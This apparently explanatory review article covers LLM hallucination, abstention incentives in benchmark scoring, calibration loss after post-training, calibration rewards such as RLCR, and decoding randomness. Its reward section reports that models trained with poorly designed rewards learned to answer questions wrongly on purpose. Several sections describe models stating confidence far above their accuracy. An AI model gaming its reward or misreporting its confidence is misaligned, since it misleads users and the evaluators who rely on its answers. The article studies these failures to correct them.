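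Missing facts also don't explain every error. Models are known for inventing references to published work, yet few of these references should be one-off facts, because they tend to appear many times in CVs, web pages and other papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They also give a simpler example of a model that is badly suited to its task. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common. A better method may remove errors of this kind. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one.

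### What a guess is worth

After pretraining, a developer could teach the model to abstain when it lacks a fact. The second part of the argument is that the usual tests give developers a reason not to. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right is worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

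| Penalty L | Guessing pays above | Value of a guess at p = 0.3 | Value of a guess at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even guessing a random birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. With a penalty of 1, a model that is 30% sure should abstain. Partial credit for abstaining can create the same incentives. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" t, guessing has the higher expected score when the probability of being right is above t, so a credit of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3.

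Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so bluffing could still score higher than admitting ignorance.

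Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, publishes a calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a calibration error of zero.

The link from benchmarks to model behaviour is the least tested part of the argument. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They propose that developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores, and that this favours choices that encourage guessing. This is plausible, but they did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which would test it directly.

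### Two models that know about the same amount

A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much abstention can matter when models have similar knowledge. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024) introduced the test, which grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those on which it isn't confident.

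| Model and condition | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Small GPT-5 model, 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, 2026 run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The first two rows come from the OpenAI summary and the other four from the *Nature* paper. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher in both ordinary comparisons, even though it makes about three times as many errors or more. When both models were prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate and made almost as many errors as o4-mini. A knowledge gap therefore can't explain the difference in errors in the ordinary comparisons. GPT-5-mini made fewer errors there because it declined to answer most of the questions it would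 have got wrong.

The model also tended to skip questions it would have got wrong. Telling it to guess raised the share of questions it answered by 61.7 percentage points but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the extra questions right, compared with 43% of those it answered without being told to guess. So it had a usable signal of when it was likely to be wrong.

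The comparison doesn't show that accuracy-based scoring caused o4-mini's tendency to answer rather than abstain, since the two models were trained differently in many ways. GPT-5-mini is also evidence against any strong version of the incentive argument. It abstained on more than half of the questions, and OpenAI released it while most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, so developers can and do train against the incentive.

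### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A closed rubric leaves the rule out, so the model has to guess the penalty for errors. When the rule is stated, the model can guess freely if errors carry no penalty and abstain more often if the penalty is high, so a single model could in principle do best under every penalty.

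To test the idea, they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first with no rule stated and then with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tried to reduce hallucinations by having each model answer twice and judge whether its answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the model gave the first one, and if not, it abstained. Each table cell gives the average score without this check, then with it.

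| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

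At penalty 0, the score is the share of right answers. At penalty 1, it is that share minus the share of wrong answers, so the error rate is the difference between the two scores. With no rule stated, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from 28% to 9% but also cut its accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject the check.

Stating the rule removed that conflict, and the check then improved the score at every penalty. The result at penalty 0 is weaker support because the prompt there told the models never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

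All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Part of that change could come from the wording, since the rule for penalty 0 forbids abstaining and the others allow it. But from penalty 1 to penalty 9 only the number in the rule changes, so the increase there is a response to the penalty. A knowledge gap alone wouldn't produce this increase, because the number in the prompt doesn't change what the model has learned. The increase suggests that the models had some estimate of their chances of being right and that their readiness to answer depended partly on the penalty for an error. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar effect in the other direction. With no rule stated, it left about 33% of questions unanswered, and when the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

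The increase in abstention was too small. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A score is negative when the share of given answers that are right is below L/(1 + L), so fewer than 75% were right at penalty 3 and fewer than 90% at penalty 9. If a model had calibrated confidence and followed the rule, each answer it gave would raise its expected score. These models must therefore have been too confident, or failed to apply the rule, or both.

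The stated rule penalized those extra guesses, so it can't have encouraged them. Something else must have caused them, such as damaged calibration or a habit of answering that one sentence in a prompt didn't undo. A complete lack of warning signs is unlikely to be the cause. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.28 when the check was run without stating the rule, and 0.18 when the rule was stated without the check. Disagreement between its two answers was a sign of likely error that GPT-5 did not fully use when it decided whether to answer.

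### Does the size of the penalty matter?

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), varying the wording of the rule and the size of the penalty separately. The prompts stated a threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and some added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
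|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at each threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, and without the line it slightly lowered abstention.

The models abstained on many questions where they would have gained points by answering. Their abstention rate stayed between 91% and 93% at all three thresholds. That would be the correct response for a model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, but such a model would be badly underconfident. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, then rescaled the resulting probability using graded answers. If the models had answered only when the rescaled probability was above 50%, they would have answered 46% of the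 questions and got 71% of those right.

Moon also tested a prompt that showed the model its own answer, stated the chance that it was right, and asked whether to give it under a threshold of 50% or 90%. A model that followed the rule would give an answer with a stated 70% chance at the 50% threshold and withhold it at the 90% threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention on its own answers by only 3.4 percentage points in the format with the added line, so being able to compare two stated numbers evidently isn't enough to make a model apply the threshold to its own answers.

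Training helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at other thresholds too. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% and 31% at a threshold of 50%, although it should answer more at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds corrected the order. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer more than 90% of the questions at a threshold of 75%. This was a small experiment on one model, so it doesn't show that training can't work.

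These results cast serious doubt on abstention rates as evidence that a model is following a scoring rule. They cast less doubt on Kalai and colleagues' own experiment, because the four frontier models abstained more when only the number changed. In a comparison on harder questions, Moon's small models did not abstain detectably more at 90% than at 75%. Models may gain the ability to use a stated threshold through scale or better post-training, but other studies that Moon cites found erratic responses in large models too. In one, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%.

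Moon's results also don't refute the claim that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing, which follows from arithmetic. They do weaken the case for open rubrics as a remedy, since a rule in the prompt can't align a model that doesn't apply it. Open rubrics are also limited because real users rarely state how serious an error would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Their three grades don't account for a hedged reply such as "I would guess...", which may be the most useful answer to a person who can check it.

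### Questions with a missing detail

If training has taught models to guess, they should also guess when a question is incomplete. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. One question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete version was "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best reply to the incomplete version is to ask which chief the user means. Because the test compares two versions of the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result.

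The five models, all with downloadable weights, asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. The rate ranged only from 31.7% to 35.9% across models. When they did answer, they were wrong 39.1% of the time on complete questions and 52.0% of the time on incomplete ones. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it was right only on the complete version in 97 and only on the incomplete version in 20.

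The wording of the answers gave little warning. The model used a hedge such as "I think" in 27.3% of its wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of its wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It named the subject it had assumed, or said that something was missing, in only 5.7% of its answers to incomplete questions. Someone who asked about "this chief" would usually be told a tribe but not which chief the model had assumed.

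Sadi and colleagues conclude that accuracy-based scoring should produce this pattern. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits others. The study varied the information in the question, not the reward for answering, and the system prompt told the models to "Answer the following question accurately and concisely", which favours an answer. A model that failed to detect the missing subject would behave the same way as one that detected it and guessed anyway. The models also asked for clarification a third of the time, so training had not taught them to guess in every case.

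Some of the guesses may also have been reasonable. The models got 48% of their answers to incomplete questions right, which is far too many for blind guesses about an unnamed chief. Sadi and colleagues note that some shortened questions still narrowed the answer considerably. The models may also have recognised questions from public benchmarks, in which case they weren't guessing.

The study's grading at first had the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. Two people scored the replies and agreed closely, but both marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, the same grade a made-up answer would get. Sadi and colleagues found this in a later check and reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

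### Abstention and error rates now

Models have improved quickly since these experiments, but their error rates depend heavily on the test, and published rates can change. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Later the same day, OpenAI changed the figure to 2% and lowered the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give the best estimate of the models' performance.

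*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score gives one point for each right answer, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and nothing for declining. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the main score because it hallucinated less.

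In Artificial Analysis' standings, the top score later rose to 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and then 44 (GPT-6 Astra). The current version of the benchmark drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on this harder set, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and declined or only partly answered about 9%.

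Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, has a rate of about 57% (12 in 21), so when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, so they almost always decline to answer instead.

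A low rate on this measure doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the same point with a model that has no knowledge of Māori, which can easily decline a question in the language, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to assess whether that is enough to answer.

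The penalty also matters for the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2. Under a penalty of 1, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so some of its wrong answers may be sensible guesses. If Artificial Analysis scored the same answers with a penalty of 3, the model's total would fall from 67 to about 43. With a penalty of 9, it would be about −29, worse than declining every question.

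## Confidence before and after a model is trained to be an assistant

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too often even when told that errors would be heavily penalized, possibly because post-training had made them too confident. Researchers can test this explanation by giving the same questions to a base model and its post-trained version.

### The same questions, before and after

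OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early comparison, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI grouped the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D into bins and plotted how often the letters in each bin were correct. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the worse calibration, because GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Post-training also greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

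Comparing different models is less informative. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to post-training.

Later studies used open models, whose developers release both versions. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested seven pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Five of the pairs are shown here:

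| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy moved by three percentage points or less in all seven pairs, so nearly all of the change was in confidence. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%, while the 12B model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

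Hu, Minixhofer and Collier also merged the two versions of each model by blending their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For Gemma 3 12B, the calibration error rose with every 10% step from the base version towards the post-trained one. An equal merge got 44.1% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, more than either original version, and had half the post-trained model's calibration error. But its score on an instruction-following test fell from 77% to 48%. Even a merge with 10% of the base version lowered the score on a test of avoiding toxic text from 86 to 58.

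Post-training also introduces a chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether the template causes the overconfidence. They ran six open models on MMLU and found an average calibration error of 0.06 for the base versions, 0.19 for the post-trained versions without the template, and 0.22 for the post-trained versions with it. Training therefore accounts for most of the increase.

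### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

In base training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% and the only alternative 30%, on questions where the first answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the average penalty to 0.673, the lowest possible value for these questions.

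The reward-based part of post-training, called reinforcement learning, instead makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Suppose the model gives the first answer with probability q and earns one point for being right. On the same questions, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is largest when q is 1. A model that gives the first answer 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while one that gives it every time earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the model towards 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time, and nothing in it penalises the mismatch.

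Human preferences can add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models, the networks that score replies during training, often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. Such a bias would affect both the wording of an answer and its probability.

If the reward is responsible, the type of post-training should matter. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example replies, and one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Imitation training uses the same logarithmic penalty as base training, but preference training does not. The preference-trained version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, even though the imitation-trained model was already an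 assistant. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite other work that identifies training on example replies as a main cause of miscalibration.

### Three measures that can disagree

In the MMLU and MMLU-Pro results, confidence means token probability. Researchers also measure confidence by asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree, or by asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase, which is the only one of these measures most users see.

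A model can state a probability correctly without matching it in its behaviour. Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe models that are told in the prompt that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. The models can repeat this figure correctly, but when asked to flip the coin, they do not give "heads" a 70% probability.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' stated percentages were much less well calibrated than their token probabilities. To get the percentages, they showed each model the four options of a question one at a time and asked how confident it was that the option was correct. The average calibration error for stated percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format, compared with 0.06 and 0.22 for token probabilities. Post-training made both measures worse, but the stated percentages were already poor before it. The base models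 may have learned to imitate the confident way people write, or they may not have responded to the request as a real question.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research that found the opposite ranking for post-trained models, with stated confidence better calibrated than token probability. The difference may come from which answers the models were asked to rate. Three of the four options in each MMLU question are wrong, so a model that gave every option 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.65. Its error would be much lower if it rated only the answers it had chosen and those were usually right.

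Where an answer appears also affects a model's confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same option either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the option was in the model's turn, by 18 points when confidence was expressed as a percentage and by 27 points when it was expressed in phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 11 and 22 points. If the models had mainly been trying to agree with the user, they would have been more confident when the option was in the user's message.

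This resembles Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply. The models had not chosen these options, so careful earlier work can't explain the extra confidence. But the prompts' wording also differed, which may account for part of the gap. When asking for percentages, one prompt referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

### Agreement over meanings

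Token probability is hard to use for open questions, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the model's confidence was 70%.

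More than 650 evaluations tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and maths questions. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by extending the argument about the logarithmic penalty from tokens to meanings. If a base model gave its most common answer 70% of the time on a set of questions, but that answer was right for only 60% of them, the model could reduce its penalty by giving less probability to every phrasing of that answer. This would require it to predict, before writing the first token, how often it will give that answer, but not to identify which answer is right. They proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such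 adjustment would reduce its penalty, but the claim that ordinary training finds these adjustments is partly conjecture.

The theory predicts that calibration may fail when a model reasons at length, because the model usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone. On the maths questions, base models that wrote a chain of thought were indeed miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. On one set of school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it led the others only modestly. For example, if an answer made up 60% of the samples and such answers were right nearly every time, the model's confidence would be about 40 points too low. Post-trained models with a chain of thought were also underconfident on that set but overconfident on a harder one.

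To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a base model's spread of final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This supports the explanation, although easier tasks could produce the same correlation.

### Chatbots and people

People are often overconfident too. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people and chatbots in five studies, on tasks that ranged from predicting American football results to identifying sketches. In one study, they asked 22 trivia questions about whether a number was above or below a given value, so random guessing would get 11 right on average. They tested 110 people once each and every chatbot 100 times. Each participant predicted its score beforehand and estimated it afterwards:

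| Participant | Right answers | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was underconfident both before and after answering the questions, so post-training doesn't always make a model's stated confidence too high. But on 30 questions about an unnamed university, the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly underconfident before answering and slightly overconfident afterward. It predicted 18.9 correct answers, got 19.3, and then estimated that it had got 20.3.

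Gemini overestimated its score by the most, but its confidence in individual answers still helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, more than any other participant's except Sonnet's. People's confidence in individual answers barely did so on this task, and their later estimates of their scores were lower than the score guessing would achieve.

The result was more extreme for the sketches. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would identify 10.0 of 20, identified 0.9 on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4. People's estimates became more accurate after the task, while Gemini's and ChatGPT's became less accurate. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how easy or hard they found a sketch, and that chatbots lack this cue. But both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the trivia questions, so the difference doesn't hold for every chatbot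 and task.

These studies included no base models, so they can't show the effect of post-training. Their sample sizes also aren't comparable, because 100 runs of one chatbot measure how much that chatbot's responses vary, while a sample of 110 people measures how much people differ from one another.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

If rewarding only correct answers leaves confidence unreliable, a reward that also grades confidence should improve it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, considers how uncertain it is, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

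R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

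The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier term alone, the same honest answer would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a similar problem arises if the Brier term has more weight than it has in RLCR. They also found that models trained with poorly designed rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose.

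Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B either with RLCR or with a reward for correctness alone. They trained one pair of models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and a second pair on maths problems. In a third of the HotpotQA examples, one of the two relevant paragraphs was missing, and in another third both were. The table shows how well each model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

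| Training and test | Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths, tested on maths | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
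| | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37 and was wrong 37% of the time, which is consistent with stating 100% confidence for almost every answer. Its calibration error was lower than the base model's only because its accuracy had risen. On the six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, its calibration was worse than the base model's.

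This is causal evidence, since the two trained models shared a starting point and training questions. Their accuracy was similar, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference in stated confidence. The prompts differed, though, because only the RLCR model learned to discuss its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to do the same, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when they told it to skip the discussion.

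But unlike the other model, the RLCR model had also practised stating its confidence. Tan and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the reward. They asked models to state their confidence under several reward formulas, and the models tended to be more overconfident when the formula punished overconfidence less. Rewarding correctness alone is the extreme case, because it doesn't punish overconfidence at all.

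RLCR is also mathematically related to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A confidence threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t). Suppose a stated confidence of q counts as answering under every threshold below q and abstaining under every threshold above it. Averaging the scores over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t) on each, gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. These are the RLCR rewards, so RLCR in effect trains a model on every penalty at once.

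### What the new reward leaves unrepaired

RLCR grades the confidence the model states, not the probability that it generates a given answer. The expected reward is still highest for the single most likely answer, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes, so training favors giving that answer every time. A model could therefore correctly state 60% confidence in an answer it gives in all 50 samples.

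The two measures also differed in the model trained only for correctness. On HotpotQA, both had a calibration error of about 0.37, but the average token probability of the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for its stated confidence. The token probabilities were too high but still distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and the model's stated confidence did not reflect this information.

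RLCR generalised only partly. Its calibration error on the six other sets was still 0.21, and the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to one question. Later papers identify the stated number as a weakness. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after such training, models use only a few confidence values and give the same ones to right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this happens because the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce in training. If it never says 40%, it can't learn when 40% would be correct.

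As a remedy, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the written number with a confidence estimate that training can adjust directly, and reports the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared on maths and code. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

### Calibration and the timing of an answer

Most of these before-and-after comparisons use open models because researchers need access to both versions. Developers of closed models may post-train them differently, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is uncertain. Measured calibration also depends on the questions asked. A model that is overconfident about history and underconfident about chemistry can look well calibrated on a mixture of the two.

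Calibration error can't show when a model settled on an answer, even if it is measured precisely. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions at 90% confidence and get 60 right, so both have a calibration error of 0.30. One commits early, picking each answer immediately and writing reasoning to fit it, while the other works through each problem and decides in the last line.

The token probability of the final answer doesn't show when the model settled on it either. Damani and colleagues note that a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, which inflates the probability of that answer at the end. If the reasoning concludes that the city is Rome, "Rome" will be almost certain as the next word, whether the model settled on it in the first sentence or the last.

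## Asking the same question many times: decoding and chance

Asking a model the same question many times shows how often it repeats a wrong answer. If the answer rarely returns, sampling probably happened to pick an unlikely answer, or the model had spread its probability over several answers. If it returns nearly every time, chance is a poor explanation. The model may have learned something false, it may have a stable bias, such as a tendency to answer "No" to questions about primes, or it may make the same mistake early in its reasoning each time.

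However, early commitment doesn't always produce errors that recur. Suppose a model opens with "Yes" in half of its replies and "No" in the other half, and always writes an explanation to match. If the right answer is "No", about five of ten fresh replies will be wrong, and the errors will look random. But if an experimenter keeps the opening "Yes" and resamples only the text after it, all ten replies will be wrong. Resampling the whole reply can therefore miss early commitment when the opening varies.

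### Randomness and factual errors

At every step, a model gives a little probability to thousands of unsuitable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) warned that sampling from all tokens risks picking one of these, and one of its samples contained an invented word, "umidauda". Searching for the most probable text led to repetition instead. As a compromise, the paper proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and samples only from those. If three tokens have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% and p is 0.9, the decoder drops the third, then picks the first 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time. A simpler method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens.

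Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured how this randomness affects facts. They had base models continue a sentence, then calculated what share of the names and similar details in the continuation did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. These are the results for prompts that were true:

| Parameters | Unsupported names, top-p | Unsupported names, greedy | Repetition, top-p | Repetition, greedy |
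|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 0.2% | 33.1% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Greedy decoding produced fewer errors at every size. Some of that advantage may come from repetition, since a text that keeps repeating a sentence contains few new claims.

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. A sentence that begins "Samuel Witwer's father is" can still end truthfully, but the next few words settle whether it does. They therefore lowered p with each token and reset it at the start of every sentence:

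pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

With p and λ both at 0.9 and a floor ω of 0.3, the value falls to 0.81 at the second token and reaches the floor at the twelfth. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, these settings cut unsupported names from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the greedy rate, with a repetition score of only 7.1%. The method also balanced accuracy and variety better than ordinary nucleus sampling with a smaller p, which suggests that where the randomness occurs matters as well as how much there is.

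More recent studies disagree about how much decoding matters. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025), Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues compared five decoding methods on 37 models. The models hallucinated less with greedy decoding and beam search than with the three sampling methods. Most of the automatic measures they examined agreed poorly with human judgement, but the choice of decoding method also made a significant difference on the most reliable measure, which used GPT-4 as a judge.

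Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, report a much larger effect. They raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps and asked each question ten times at every step. Accuracy fell steadily in all five models, and some of the smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. But they had kept only questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall.

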